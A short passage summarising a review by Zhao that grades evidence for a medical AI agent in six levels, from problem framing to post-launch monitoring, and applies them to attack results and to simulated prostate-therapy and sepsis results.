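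Zhao's review sorts the evidence for a medical agent into six levels. The first three cover whether the problem is posed sensibly, whether past data can support the comparison, and how well the agent is estimated to perform. The fourth is stress testing, which includes attacks, and the last two are studies in real care and monitoring after launch. Each level depends on the earlier ones, so an attack result based on two matching patients fails at the second level, however thorough the search for attacks was. The prostate and sepsis results come from simulations and old records. AT50 is the only one of the prostate policies backed by a trial in adaptive therapy, although it did much worse than the learned agent in the simulator.
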